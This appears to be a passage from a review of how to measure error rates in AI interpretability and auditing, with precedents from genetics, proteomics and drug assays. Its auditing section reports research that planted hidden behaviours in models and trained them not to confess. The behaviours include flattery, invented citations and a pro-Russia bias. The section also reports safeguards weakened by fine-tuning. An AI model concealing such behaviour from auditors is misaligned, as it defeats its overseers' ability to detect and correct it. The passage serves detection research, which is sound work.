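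For each feature, the team found the words and short phrases that activated it most strongly in the reasoning text. They inserted a few of these into ordinary text at the start, scattered throughout, in place of other words, or together with the words that usually precede them. They then classified the feature by the largest increase in its activity under any of these methods. The table covers the 14 combinations from their main experiments.

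| Effect of the inserted words | Cohen's d | Range per 100 features | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 0.8 or more | 23–66 | 44 |
| Medium | 0.5 to 0.8 | 6–16 | 12 |
| Small | 0.2 to 0.5 | 14–25 | 18 |
| Negligible | Below 0.2, or not significant | 10–55 | 26 |

Ma and colleagues report that between 45% and 90% of the candidates responded to the inserted words. That figure includes small effects, which are weak evidence against a label. A feature that tracked reasoning might respond slightly to "therefore", because the word is a sign that an argument is under way. Even a large effect shows only that the word is enough to raise the feature's activity, and the feature may respond to other things too. Taking the largest of several effects also makes a positive result more likely. Inserting random words in the same ways would show how much activity any disruption of the text causes.

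The test also works better for some labels than others. A feature labelled "French text" should respond when someone inserts French words, so that response isn't evidence against the label.

### A mechanism that favours cues

Ma and colleagues also explain why an autoencoder might learn cues rather than the behaviour that accompanies them. Suppose reasoning text always activates one direction, corresponding to a recurring word, while everything else about reasoning varies from text to text across many other directions. In the simplest version of the model, a penalty of λ on the total strength of the active units sets any component smaller than λ/2 to zero and shrinks the rest by λ/2.

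Suppose λ is 0.5, so the cut-off is 0.25. A cue with a strength of 1 then survives with a strength of 0.75. Suppose the variable part also has a typical total length of 1. If it is spread over 4 directions, its components have a typical size of 0.5, and about 62% of them survive. If it is spread over 100 directions, their typical size is 0.1, and only about 1% survive. The autoencoder therefore keeps the cue and loses most of the variable part, even though both started out equally strong.

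The calculation assumes that the autoencoder already has a unit for each of these directions and leaves out how training chooses the units. It shows how the failure could happen, but we need the experiments to find out whether it does.

### Searching for counterexamples

For features that hardly responded to inserted words, Ma and colleagues used a language model, Gemini 3 Pro, to search for counterexamples. They gave the model the texts on which a feature was most active, and it proposed a pattern that the feature might detect. It then wrote text that fitted the pattern but contained no reasoning, such as a chatty complaint about a noisy coffee machine. It also paraphrased the reasoning texts to keep their content but avoid the pattern.

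A text without reasoning counted as a counterexample if the feature's activity exceeded half of its maximum on the original reasoning texts. A paraphrase counted as one if the activity stayed below 5% of that maximum. The search ran for up to ten rounds, stopping early if it found three counterexamples of each kind.

The team examined 248 features this way and classified none as a genuine reasoning feature. Of the language model's verdicts, 236 were high-confidence. Many of the features seemed to respond to phrases that introduce a plan, such as "Let's break down", or to formal openings such as "We are given".

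If the 248 features were independent and the procedure always recognised a genuine reasoning feature, the 95% upper bound on the share of genuine ones would be about 1.2%. But the main experiments include no positive control to show whether a genuine feature could pass. Ten rounds of deliberate searching might find three exceptions to almost any label, especially since the same language model writes the texts and gives the verdict. One possible control is an artificial feature that is active exactly when independent human readers find reasoning in a text. If the procedure rejected that feature, some of its supposed counterexamples must have been mislabelled.

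The conference version of the study, *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, states for lay readers that shallow cues can explain most of the candidates. This is plausible, but the word test shows a large effect for fewer than half of them, and the rest of the argument relies on the uncontrolled search for counterexamples. The study also examined only single features. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that if a model represented reasoning through many features together, their tests would not detect it.

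### Closely matched negative sentences

Automatic descriptions of features are often too broad, and the usual way of scoring them can hide this. Suppose a feature is active only on praise for actors, but a language model describes it as "favourable film reviews". If a researcher tests the description on 50 sentences that activate the feature and 50 random sentences about cookery or sport, it classifies all 100 correctly. If the researcher replaces the random sentences with favourable ones about a film's plot or music, the description wrongly predicts activity on all 50 of them, and its accuracy falls to 50%.

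Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025) turned this idea into an automatic test in *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*. The test selects negative sentences similar to those that activate the feature, which makes an overly broad description much easier to refute. They report that the test exposed biases in existing interpretation methods. They also proposed descriptions with several components, for features that respond to more than one thing, and a procedure that refines each description step by step.

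For feature 8905, the matched sentences could be pairs of equal length that share most words but differ in sentiment, such as "the plot is never dull" and "the plot is ever dull". A feature that tracks sentiment should respond differently to the two, while one that tracks length or the word "dull" should not. Passing this test would support the description of what activates the feature, but it would not show whether the model uses the feature.

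### Why observation does not determine the effect of a change

Researchers often find a feature by observing its activity and then use it to change a model's behaviour. Steering adds a multiple of the feature's direction to the activations, and ablation removes the feature, usually by setting its strength to zero. In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, Guo, Li and Chen (2026) argue that a feature's observed activity generally does not determine what steering or ablating it will do.

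Suppose that two internal units always have the same activation on natural text, and that the model's output equals the activation of the second. A regression of the output on the first unit has a slope of 1, but raising the first unit alone by 1 doesn't change the output. If the output equaled the first unit's activation instead, the observations on natural text would be identical, but the same intervention would raise the output by 1.

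The same argument applies to any function that fits all the observed activations and outputs. We can add a term that is zero at every observed point but slopes in a direction along which the observations never vary. The new function fits the data equally well but predicts a different effect for any intervention that moves the activations in that direction. Since the added slope can have any value, the data determine neither the size nor the sign of the effect.

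In Guo and colleagues' experiments, each group of comparable prompts had at most 11 members. The activations of 11 prompts can differ along at most ten directions, while the full space has thousands, and the typical steering intervention lay almost entirely outside the observed range. More prompts would cover more directions, so the result is a limit on what a given set of texts can establish. It also relies on allowing a broad class of possible functions, and a researcher who knows more about the function can establish more from the same texts.

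Someone with access to the model's weights does know more, because they can calculate the gradient, the slope of the output with respect to each activation. Guo and colleagues use it to predict the effect of an intervention:

predicted effect = average over prompts of the sum of (change in each activation × slope of the output for that activation).

A single backward pass, the same kind of calculation used to adjust the weights during training, gives all the slopes for a prompt. It takes little enough compute to run before the tests for surface cues.

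### Predicting what ablation will do

Guo and colleagues compared gradients with probes on four models and eleven tasks, such as naming a country's capital or adding numbers. They used 7,063 prompts to select features and another 1,755 to test the predictions. Each probe was a linear fit between a feature's activity at the prompt's last token and the probability of the answer. The table shows how often each method correctly predicted the sign of the effect, counting only single-feature ablations that changed the output.

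| Model | Gradient | Probe |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 92% | 21% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 91% | 22% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 93% | 17% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 97% | 35% |

The disagreement rates of 65% to 83% count predictions of zero as well as predictions in the wrong direction. A probe that reads only the last token predicts no effect for a feature that is active only on earlier tokens. In GPT-2 and the two Gemma models, the probe predicted a negligible effect for about a third of the selected features, while the gradient predicted a larger one. Probes that averaged over all positions missed fewer of these effects but still tended to overstate effect sizes.

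One example shows how far the two rankings can differ. Gemma 2 9B gave "Turkish" a probability of 0.349 as the continuation of "In Turkey, people commonly speak". An observational method had selected 39 features for the task. Removing the top-ranked feature hardly changed the probability, but removing the 23rd raised it to 0.403, even though that changed the activations only a quarter as much. The team chose this example after seeing the overall results, so it doesn't measure how common the problem is.

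Gradients reliably predict the effects of steering only when the steps are not too large. For small steps, the predicted and measured effects were almost identical. When a step was as large as the feature's highest observed activation, the predicted sign was still right for nearly all features. At five times that size, the measured effect in most cases differed from the predicted effect by more than half the size of the prediction. Researchers who plan to steer strongly therefore need to measure the effect at that strength.

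### When an intervention misleads

An intervention on a feature can change the model's output without confirming the feature's label. Ma and colleagues amplified three supposed reasoning features in Gemma 3 12B by twice each feature's maximum activity, then retested the model on AIME and on GPQA, a set of difficult four-option science questions. The unaltered model scored 26.7% on AIME and 37.9% on GPQA. The table shows the change in percentage points after amplifying each feature.

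| Amplified feature | Change on AIME | Change on GPQA |
|---|---|---|
| 1053 | −6.7 | −24.3 |
| 0 | −16.7 | −17.7 |
| 578 | none | −4.6 |

The 24-point fall on GPQA is large, although the study's abstract describes the changes as minimal. The resulting score of 13.6% is well below the 25% expected from guessing, so the model probably often failed to give a usable answer. Disturbing almost any direction could cause this kind of damage. To show that the damage is specific to reasoning, the researchers would need to amplify random features by the same amount and test the model on tasks that require no reasoning.

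Making a targeted change with a feature also doesn't prove that its label is right. Korznikov and colleagues edited facts in a model about as well with a partly random autoencoder as with a fully trained one. A direction can therefore help change an output even when training did not shape it to represent the fact being edited.

The opposite error is to dismiss a feature because removing it has little effect. The model may hold the same information elsewhere, or the autoencoder may have split it among several features. In *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) examined features that are active on only one token in the model's vocabulary, so the correct label is obvious. Their analysis covered 3.9 million features from six models and three families of autoencoders. Deleting a single-token feature lowered the model's score for that token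 in 178 of 208 layer conditions, after correction for multiple comparisons.

The size of the lasting effect depended on the autoencoder's family. In the LlamaScope family, the token recovered to within twice its original rank 96% to 98% of the time, so a token that had ranked fifth would usually end up tenth or better. Features from the GemmaScope and BatchTopK families had a stronger causal role. Results differed more between families than between sizes within a family, and Cho and colleagues suspect the training recipe is the reason. A weak effect in one autoencoder is therefore poor evidence that the model doesn't use a concept.

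Conversely, an autoencoder can recover the right direction yet produce a feature with no causal role. In *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, Bal (2026) criticises the field for relying mainly on correlational measures of recovery.

### Correcting for many interventions

A researcher who ablates hundreds of features and reports those with an effect faces the same multiple-testing problem as one who searches for correlations. Khera's *Anytime-Valid Hypothesis Testing for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Validation* combines ablation with control of the false discovery rate. The method runs the model with and without a feature on a series of prompts and updates an e-value, a measure of evidence whose average is at most 1 if the feature is unnecessary. An unnecessary feature's e-value has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, so the researcher can check the results after every prompt.

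Reporting six of 89 candidate features with a false discovery rate of at most 5% requires each of the six to have an e-value of at least 89/(6 × 0.05), or about 297. The 5% limit holds even when the features' results depend on one another. On an artificial task with known answers, the method made no false discoveries in ten runs.

Khera then tested GPT-2 on sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", where the right continuation is "Mary". The method found six of the 89 candidate features necessary, and five of them had published interpretations that fitted the task. Knockoffs based on a normal distribution found none in the same data.

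At a false discovery rate of 5%, the knockoff rule described above cannot report any hits unless it has at least 20. If only about six features matter, it will usually return an empty list however clear the evidence. The comparison therefore does not show that knockoffs failed to detect strong effects. The methods also test different claims, because a feature can be necessary for the output without adding information beyond what the other features provide.

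### Checking explanations against known binding sites

All these tests assume that the method would find the right answer if it were there. Genetics offers a way to check this assumption, because biologists have located many of the short stretches of DNA where particular proteins bind. Zhou, Huang and Li (2026), in *Position*, used these binding sites to test explanations of neural networks that predict whether a protein will bind to a DNA sequence.

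They chose five proteins and three models, and applied five methods that score how much each letter of the sequence contributed to the prediction. For each sequence, they considered every stretch the same length as the real binding site, took the one with the highest total score, and measured how much it overlapped the site. An overlap of 1 is a perfect match. The results below are for one of the models, Nucleotide Transformer v3.

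| Protein | Reason for including it | Typical overlap |
|---|---|---|
| CTCF | Long, distinct site that should be easy to find | Above 0.5 |
| MAX | Also meant to be easy | 0.2–0.4 |
| GATA1 | Short site of about six letters | 0.2–0.4, and near 0 for one method |
| SP1 | Prefers regions rich in the letters G and C | Near 0 |
| TBP | Prefers regions rich in A and T | Near 0 |

A researcher who had tested only CTCF would have concluded that the methods work. MAX was also meant to be a positive control, so its poor result shows that the methods can do poorly even on cases that seem easy. The methods also disagreed with one another, and no pair's scores for the same sequence had an average rank correlation above 0.4.

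The near-zero results may mean that the methods failed to find what the model used, or that the model ignored the binding site and relied on the overall mix of letters around it. In the second case, an explanation that missed the site could still describe the model correctly. When Zhou and colleagues masked the highest-scoring letters, the predictions for SP1 and TBP hardly changed. This would happen if the methods had chosen the wrong letters, but also if the model used the overall mix, which masking a few letters barely affects. Comparing explanations with known binding sites therefore tests the model and the explanation method together. Testing the method alone requires a model known to use the site.

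Selected examples would have hidden these failures, because some sequences gave a good match for almost every protein. Zhou and colleagues used a language model to extract information from 3,575 papers that applied such methods in genomics. In the extracted data, 86% of the papers relied on a single method, and most reported only one to three successful cases. A person who checked 100 of the papers agreed with 98% of the extracted information.

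Their recommendations, like the tests for features, run from least to most demanding. The first is to compare several methods with one another and with random scores, and to report results for all cases rather than chosen ones. If the methods disagree strongly or do no better than random, Zhou and colleagues advise stopping there. Masking experiments and comparisons with databases come next, and laboratory experiments last. For the laboratory experiments, they recommend choosing cases from the whole range of scores and registering them in advance, because testing only the highest scores would not show what the method misses.

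There is no database of correct answers for sentiment features, but researchers can test their search method on easier cases. The single-token features that Cho and colleagues studied have obvious labels, and a search for a particular word should find them. If the method misses them, its failure to find a sentiment feature means little. Finding them is about as easy as the CTCF case, so success doesn't show how well the method detects a concept spread across many different words.

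## Searching models for hidden behaviour with planted and clean cases

Developers also search whole models for behaviour that nobody intended or that somebody has concealed, such as a tendency to favour one country in political discussions. In an automated audit, one language model (the investigator) prompts the model under examination (the target), follows up suspicious answers, sometimes inspects the target's activations, and reports any suspected hidden behaviour. An audit can take only a few minutes, so a developer can screen every new model this way. As with any screening, there is a risk of false positives.

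Researchers train a known behaviour into planted models and use them as positive controls. Clean models, which have not had this training, serve as negative controls.

### AuditBench

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) planted 14 behaviours in copies of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta. The behaviours include flattery, inventing citations about AI safety, and a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. They trained half of the copies on 3,000 conversations that demonstrated the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones, and the other half on 40,000 invented documents describing a fictional model with the behaviour.

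Many of these copies admitted the behaviour when asked, so the team also trained them not to confess. One method used only examples in which the model did not confess. The other, KTO, also penalised examples in which it did, and suppressed confessions more strongly. Combining 14 behaviours, two ways of planting them and two ways of preventing confessions gave 56 models, all of which showed their behaviour more strongly than the unmodified Llama did.

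The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5. After writing 25,000 tokens, it had to name ten behaviours the target might have. The audit succeeded if another language model judged that any of the ten matched the planted behaviour. The team ran 16 audits of each target with each of 13 sets of tools.

This is a generous measure of power, because a report can contain nine wrong guesses and still count as a success. An investigator that knew the 14 behaviours and named ten of them at random would succeed 71% of the time without asking the target anything. The real investigator did not have the list, but its success rates still include any guesses that matched by luck.

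| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Target continues plain text, helper model writes the prompts | 58.0% |
| Target writes the user's messages, helper model writes the prompts | 53.2% |
| Target must begin its answer with given words, helper model writes the prompts | 51.6% |
| The same three tools without the helper model | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Summaries from Petri, another auditing agent | 30.9% |
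| Steering the target towards honesty | 22.3% |

The helper model made the difference because it generated up to 100 varied prompts at a time. Left to itself, the investigator did not use the plain-text tool at all in two thirds of the audits where it was available.

Some tools hindered the investigation by producing false leads. Targets steered towards honesty often confessed to faults they did not have, and the investigator spent its time pursuing these. Investigators given Petri's summaries questioned the target about a third as often as those without them, and half of the investigators with summaries used their questions to test ideas from the summaries, such as self-preservation.

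Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit overall. In one showcase example, they increased the number of audits that detected a model's planted opposition to AI regulation from 1 to 8 out of 16. But this model was among the 12 of 56 on which the team had tuned its tools, and three other tools found the same behaviour in 14 or 15 audits.

The target's training affected the results as much as the tools did. Averaged over all sets of tools, the investigator succeeded in 51.3% of audits when the target had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confessing, compared with 22.2% when it had learned from conversations and had the stronger training, KTO. On this harder group, 9 of the 12 added tools did worse than ordinary chat, and none improved on it by more than 2.1 percentage points. On the easier group, the investigator succeeded in 86.6% of audits with the plain-text tool,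 probably because continuing a text resembles the way those models learned the behaviour.

AuditBench contains no clean models, so it provides no false positive rate. It uses the unmodified Llama only as a reference for how often each behaviour occurs in a model that wasn't trained to show it. Adding clean models would also require a different score, because an investigator that must name ten behaviours will name ten for a clean model too. The investigator would need to be able to report nothing, or to rate how strongly it suspects the target.

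A guess that does not match the planted behaviour can still be right. Sheshadri and colleagues had a language model scan 11,060 audit transcripts for behaviour they had not planted. In about 20% of the transcripts, the target model continued past its own answer and wrote the user's reply too. The team traced this to an error in the KTO training data, retrained the affected models and repeated all the experiments. The other oddities the scan flagged recurred in fewer than 1% of about 17,000 repeat attempts, so they may have been due to chance.

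### Testing each model for the others' secrets

Planted models can supply some negative controls, because a model with one planted secret lacks all the others. Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, used such controls to check a method that describes in words what fine-tuning (further training on a narrower set of data) has changed inside a model. The method runs the original and the fine-tuned model on the same text and subtracts one set of activations from the other. A separate network, trained to describe activations, then describes the difference.

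The targets were fine-tuned versions of four open models, with 20 versions per model. Each of a model's 20 versions had learned to conceal a different secret word, such as "moon" or "gold". For each model, pairing the 20 targets with the 20 words gives 400 combinations. A mention of the word counts as a hit in the 20 combinations where the word is the target's own, and as a false positive in the other 380.

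Most wrong words were rare, but "book" and, to a lesser extent, "song" appeared for many targets. With Qwen2.5-7B, "book" appeared in 40% of the results for models with a different secret, so it could be at most 2.5 times as likely to appear for the "book" model as for the others. Without the cross-check against other models, "book" would have looked like one of the method's best successes. Blasi Núñez and colleagues therefore advise comparing each description with those of other fine-tuned models before interpreting it.

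The team also used the cross-check after training the describing network further with a reward for naming the secret word, since that reward could have simply taught the network to mention more nouns. On seven Qwen models whose secret words were not used in this training, mentions of the right word rose from 9.2% to 35.8%. Most wrong words stayed below 2%, though "snow" reached 12.6% for one target. With Gemma 3 12B, mentions of the right word rose only from 5.9% to 10.0%.

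This check would miss an error common to all the targets. In one variant of the training, nearly all descriptions came to include phrases about secrets or guessing games, regardless of the input. These descriptions were accurate because every target did have a secret. But a network that always reports a secret would also produce a false positive on every clean model, and the researcher can discover that only by testing clean models.

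Researchers could run a similar check on AuditBench's existing audits by comparing the ten guesses about each target with the 13 behaviours it lacks. This would show how often guesses match by luck. Some matches would be hard to judge because behaviours overlap, such as flattery and agreeing with users who are wrong.

### An audit with benign models

Some companies let customers fine-tune their models, and a customer can use this to make a model harmful. In *Detecting Adversarial Fine-Tuning with Auditing Agents*, Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025) measured the false positive and false negative rates of an AI agent that looks for such fine-tuning. The agent, Claude Sonnet 4, could inspect the customer's training data and question both the original and the fine-tuned model. It then gave a risk score from 0 to 10. The team ran the audit 20 times on each of eight harmful models and five benign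 ones.

With all the tools, the investigator detected 56.2% of the harmful cases at a false positive rate of 1%. Allowing 5% false positives raised detection only to 60.1%, and allowing none lowered it to 6.2%.

The 1% rate is one false alarm in 100 audits of benign models. If the audits were independent, the 95% upper bound on the true rate would be 4.7%. But they cover only five models, and repeated audits of one model provide little information about others. If the investigator regularly flags a certain kind of benign model, and none of the five was of that kind, the 95% upper bound on that kind's share of all benign models would be 45%, even if the five were a random sample. The team deliberately included difficult benign cases, which may have raised the rate.

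The detection rate is also unstable. At 1% false positives, it fell from 56.2% to 4.2% when the investigator could not run code, but at 5% false positives the two versions were almost equal (59.5% and 60.1%). A few high scores for benign models probably account for most of the gap at 1%. The 56.2% is also the best result from nine sets of tools, and the team set the score threshold on the same audits it used to measure performance.

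Combining audits improved detection. In one experiment, another investigator read the reports of ten separate audits and then did its own investigation. It detected 49.4% of harmful cases without a false positive, compared with 5.6% for single audits with the same tools.

### When the benign label is disputed

Ordinary fine-tuning can unintentionally weaken a model's safeguards. One of the five benign models was trained on Alpaca, a common set of instructions and answers, and in one audit it answered a harmful request that the original model refused. Another, trained on Kashmiri texts, sometimes responded to harmful requests in that language instead of refusing, although the answers were mostly incoherent. A third, trained to link protein sequences to diseases, answered some harmful requests in that subject area that the original refused.

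An alarm about these models is a false positive if it is for harmful intent by the customer, but may be correct if it is for safeguards weakened by fine-tuning. Egler and colleagues count all five models as benign, but concede that the investigator sometimes had good reasons for its high scores. They also note that a strong investigator can get harmful answers from a benign model, so some of the harm it reports may come from its persistence.

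The dispute matters more at lower thresholds. The 1% rate applies when an alarm requires a score of at least 9. In the reports that the team published as examples, the Alpaca model scored 2, the Kashmiri model 4 and the protein model 6, so none would count as an alarm. But one of the harmful models also scored 6. A threshold low enough to catch it would also flag the protein model, and the measured false positive rate would depend on how the researchers had labelled that model.

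Researchers could label the models before the audit by measuring how often each one refuses harmful requests before and after fine-tuning, and counting a model as "affected" if its refusal rate fell by at least a set amount. One audit found that the Alpaca model gave harmful responses to 7.33% of a benchmark's 330 prompts, compared with 5.33% for the original model, a difference small enough that it could be due to chance.

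### Precision when hidden behaviour is rare

Most of the models in the study were harmful, so its flags were nearly always right. At the 1% threshold, about 90 of 91 flagged audits were of harmful models. A company would have a much smaller share of harmful models. If it audited 10,000 fine-tuned models and 100 were harmful, then at the study's rates it would flag 56 of the harmful models and 99 of the 9,900 benign ones, so 36% of the flagged models would be harmful.

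| Models that are harmful | False positive rate | Detection rate | Flagged models that are truly harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 1% | 56.2% | 86% |
| 1 in 100 | 1% | 56.2% | 36% |
| 1 in 100 | 5% | 60.1% | 11% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1% | 56.2% | 5% |

Raising the false positive rate from 1% to 5% finds four more harmful models per 10,000 screened but adds about 400 false alarms. The 1% rate is also uncertain. If the true rate were 4.7% and detection stayed at 56.2%, there would be nearly as many extra false alarms, and only 11% of the flagged models would be harmful.

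A precision of 36% is useful if a flag leads to a closer examination instead of a ban. A second audit with independent errors would raise precision to 97%, but only 32 of the 100 harmful models would fail both audits. In practice the gain would be smaller, because a second audit, like a retest in a drug screen, doesn't remove systematic errors. Having a person review the training data would be a better follow-up. The first audit also misses 44 harmful models, and how to weigh these against the 99 false alarms depends on how much harm a missed model could do.

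### Are planted behaviours easier to find?

Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that their planted behaviours may be easier to find than natural ones. They cite Julian Minder and colleagues, who found that fine-tuning changes a small, readable part of what a model represents. A behaviour that emerges during ordinary training may be spread more widely. The secret words provide some support for this concern, because Blasi Núñez and colleagues could often read them from activations at positions before the user's prompt, without the target producing any text.

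The main argument for using planted models anyway is that nobody can calculate a detection rate for unknown behaviours. Researchers can also make the planted cases harder, as AuditBench did by training models not to confess and by varying how they learned the behaviour. The drop from 51.3% to 22.2% shows that this works, but also how much a detection rate depends on how the behaviour was planted. The ranking of the tools also changed between the groups, so a developer cannot assume that natural behaviours lower every tool's success by the same proportion. Sheshadri and colleagues do not claim to know which group best resembles future models, and recommend testing tools on many kinds of model.

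Evidence from behaviours that nobody planted is scarce. A routine scan found one, the habit of writing the user's replies, but it was conspicuous and the models had not been trained to hide it. For well-concealed natural behaviour, the detection rate for planted behaviour is probably closer to an upper limit than to an estimate. This is a general problem with applying error rates from controls to real cases. If the true detection rate in the fine-tuning example were 28% instead of 56%, 22% of the flagged models would be harmful instead of 36%, and the audit would miss 72 of the 100 harmful models.

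## Standards that fix an error rate and leave the method open

Egler and colleagues measured their audit's false positive rate themselves, on models they had chosen and with a threshold they had set using the same results. A company that buys an audit needs better assurance that the error rate will hold for its own models. A performance standard could provide this. It specifies a required result, such as a maximum false positive rate, and lets the auditor decide how to achieve it.

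Many testing rules instead prescribe a method or list what to report. The table shows how each kind of rule would apply to the contamination test in which a model is given the beginning of a published problem and has to complete the rest.

| Kind of rule | Example |
|---|---|
| Prescribed method | Count a completion as a hit if its word overlap with the original is at least 0.75 |
| Reporting checklist | State the overlap threshold and how much of each problem the model saw |
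| Performance standard | Flag at most 5% of problems the model cannot have seen, and at least 80% of those in its training data |

The error rate can vary even when a standard prescribes the threshold. In Anand's experiments, this threshold gave about six times as many false positives when the models saw 80% of each problem as when they saw 60%. A checklist would show which setting the researcher used, but not how often it produces false positives. The performance standard limits the rate directly and lets researchers switch to a better test. It is harder to enforce because someone has to supply problems whose status is known.

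### Four precedents

Several fields that faced false findings before AI research did now have standards that fix an error rate, though some also prescribe parts of the method.

| Field | What the rule fixes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Genetics | A p-value below 5×10⁻⁸, and replication in new people | Sample, equipment and statistical model |
| Proteomics | An estimated share of false matches, usually 1% | Matching software and its scoring system |
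| Mapping of protein binding sites (ENCODE) | Agreement between repeated experiments | In principle, the program that finds the sites |
| Drug measurement (ICH M10) | Accuracy on known samples in every run | Much of the assay's design |

**Genetics.** Until the late 2000s, many researchers studied a disease by choosing a "candidate gene" with a plausible role in it and comparing a few hundred patients with healthy people. They usually counted a p-value below 0.05 as a finding. *No Support for Historical Candidate Gene or Candidate Gene-by-Interaction Hypotheses for Major Depression* (Border et al., 2019) tested 18 genes that had each appeared in at least ten earlier studies of depression, using samples of between 62,138 and 443,264 people. It found no clear evidence that any of the best-known variants affected depression, alone or in combination with experiences such as childhood trauma.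 As a group, the 18 genes were no more strongly associated with depression than other genes were. That comparison works like a negative control, and it suggests that the earlier studies had identified relevant genes little better than random choice would have.

Genome-wide studies test variants across all the chromosomes. Neighbouring variants tend to be inherited together, so testing the common variants in people of European ancestry amounts to roughly a million independent tests. The field shares a significance threshold of 5×10⁻⁸, a Bonferroni correction that divides 0.05 by a million. Researchers also look for the same association in a second group of people.

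Detecting a given effect with 80% power at this threshold takes about five times as many people as at 0.05. Depression researchers went several years without findings, and a 2013 analysis of 9,240 patients found no variant that met the threshold. Geneticists pooled their samples instead of relaxing the threshold, and in 2018 Naomi Wray and colleagues reported 44 regions of the genome associated with depression, using data on about 135,000 patients.

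The threshold controls the error rate only if the p-values are valid. If patients and healthy volunteers differ in ancestry, thousands of variants will differ in frequency between the groups for reasons unrelated to the disease. Geneticists therefore check whether the typical test statistic across the genome is larger than chance would produce. The threshold also depends on the population. People of African ancestry have more independent variants, so the same family-wise error rate requires a stricter threshold.

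**Proteomics.** A mass spectrometer breaks up peptides, which are short pieces of protein, and records the masses of the fragments. Software then looks for the best match in a database of known peptides. To estimate how many matches are wrong, researchers add a decoy for each real sequence, often by reversing or shuffling it. The decoys should not occur in the sample, so any match to one is false. If wrong matches land on decoys as often as on real sequences,

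estimated false discovery rate = (decoy matches above the threshold + 1) / (real-sequence matches above the threshold).

With 10,000 matches to real sequences and 99 to decoys, the estimated false discovery rate is 1%. The knockoff method uses the same reasoning when it counts hits on artificial copies. The estimate fails if the software treats decoys differently from incorrect matches to real sequences. For example, a machine-learning step might learn to recognise decoys, which would make the estimate too low.

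Bo Wen and colleagues (2025) tested for this in *Assessment of false discovery rate control in tandem mass spectrometry analysis using entrapment*. In an entrapment test, the researcher adds sequences that are absent from the sample, such as those of another species, and the software treats them as ordinary candidates. If there are r entrapment sequences for every real one,

estimated false share = entrapment matches × (1 + 1/r) / all reported matches.

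The factor 1 + 1/r allows for wrong matches to real sequences, which the researcher cannot detect. Suppose r is 1 and a program claims a 1% error rate, but 150 of its 10,000 reported matches are to entrapment sequences. The estimated false share is 3%, whereas omitting the factor would give 1.5%, which is only a lower bound. Wen and colleagues found that some earlier tests had used such a lower bound as evidence that a program controlled its errors, and that others had used an invalid formula.

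They then used entrapment to test widely used programs. For data-independent acquisition, a way of running the spectrometer that fragments many peptides at once, none of the programs consistently kept to its claimed error rate. The excess was larger for proteins than for peptides. One reason to expect this is that correct matches tend to fall on the same proteins, while false ones scatter. If 9,900 correct matches belong to 1,000 proteins and 100 false ones fall on 100 others, 1% of the matches are false but 9% of the proteins are. A standard therefore has to define what counts as one error.

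The Encyclopedia of DNA Elements (ENCODE) is a public project that maps the working parts of the genome. To find where a protein binds to DNA, researchers extract the protein with the DNA attached, sequence that DNA, and look for places in the genome where many of the sequences overlap. ENCODE requires them to run the experiment on at least two separately grown or collected samples, called biological replicates.

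ENCODE compares the replicates using the irreproducible discovery rate. It ranks the candidate sites in each replicate by strength. True sites tend to rank high in both replicates, while the ranks of noise in one replicate are unrelated to those in the other. A statistical model uses this difference to estimate how likely each site is to be noise. ENCODE also compares the number of sites found in each replicate alone. The larger number should be less than twice the smaller, so replicates with 30,000 and 12,000 sites would miss the target.

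The calculation needs only ranks, so it works with many programs for finding sites. But ENCODE still prescribes much of the method, including the amount of sequencing and a common software pipeline. Requiring replicates to agree does not remove artefacts that affect both. Some regions of the genome give a strong signal in almost every experiment, so ENCODE keeps a list of them to exclude.

Many sparse autoencoder features would fail a replicate rule. Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders with about 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B, changing only the random starting weights. Only about 30% of the features appeared in more than one autoencoder. A feature that appears only once may still be real, because each autoencoder finds only some of the directions a model uses. The rule would therefore reject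 real features along with false ones.

**ICH M10.** The International Council for Harmonisation, which brings together drug regulators and companies, adopted the M10 guideline in 2022 for laboratories that measure drug levels in patients' blood. Every run includes quality-control samples with known low, medium and high concentrations. For chromatography assays, at least two thirds of these samples, and at least half at each concentration, must measure within 15% of the true value. Otherwise the laboratory rejects the run, including the patients' results.

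With six control samples, two at each concentration, this is a lenient test of any one run. A run passes 96% of the time if each reading has a 90% chance of being within the limit, and still passes 30% of the time if that chance is only 50%. M10 also requires laboratories to validate the assay before using it, which includes testing blank samples from several people. They must also measure some of the patients' samples twice, because a patient's blood contains breakdown products of the drug that the prepared samples lack. At least two thirds of the repeat measurements must agree with the first to within 20%.

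### What AI guidance asks for

AI evaluators have plenty of guidance on good practice, but little of it limits how often an evaluation may be wrong. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a draft guide to automated benchmarks, NIST AI 800-2, in January 2026. It covers choosing benchmarks, running them and reporting the results. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes the practices as preliminary and voluntary. *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* (Smith, 2026) lists several recommendations, including that evaluators report confidence intervals or standard errors and avoid claims beyond what the benchmark tested. An evaluator could follow both with an interval of any width, so they guide reporting but don't set an error rate. NIST took comments until 31 March and does not appear to have published a final version.

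NIST AI 800-3, published in February 2026, deals with calculating uncertainty. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) analyses 22 language models on three benchmarks and distinguishes a model's accuracy on a benchmark's fixed questions from its accuracy on all questions of that kind. According to NIST's *New Report*, some pairs of models may differ significantly on the fixed questions but not on all questions of that kind, because the broader comparison also has to allow for the choice of questions. A claim that one model is better is therefore incomplete until the evaluator says which accuracy it refers to.

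NIST also states that no single formula suits every evaluation. A performance standard could accommodate this by accepting any formula whose 95% intervals contain the right answer in at least 95% of simulations where that answer is known. Keller and colleagues tested their statistical methods on simulated data of this kind.

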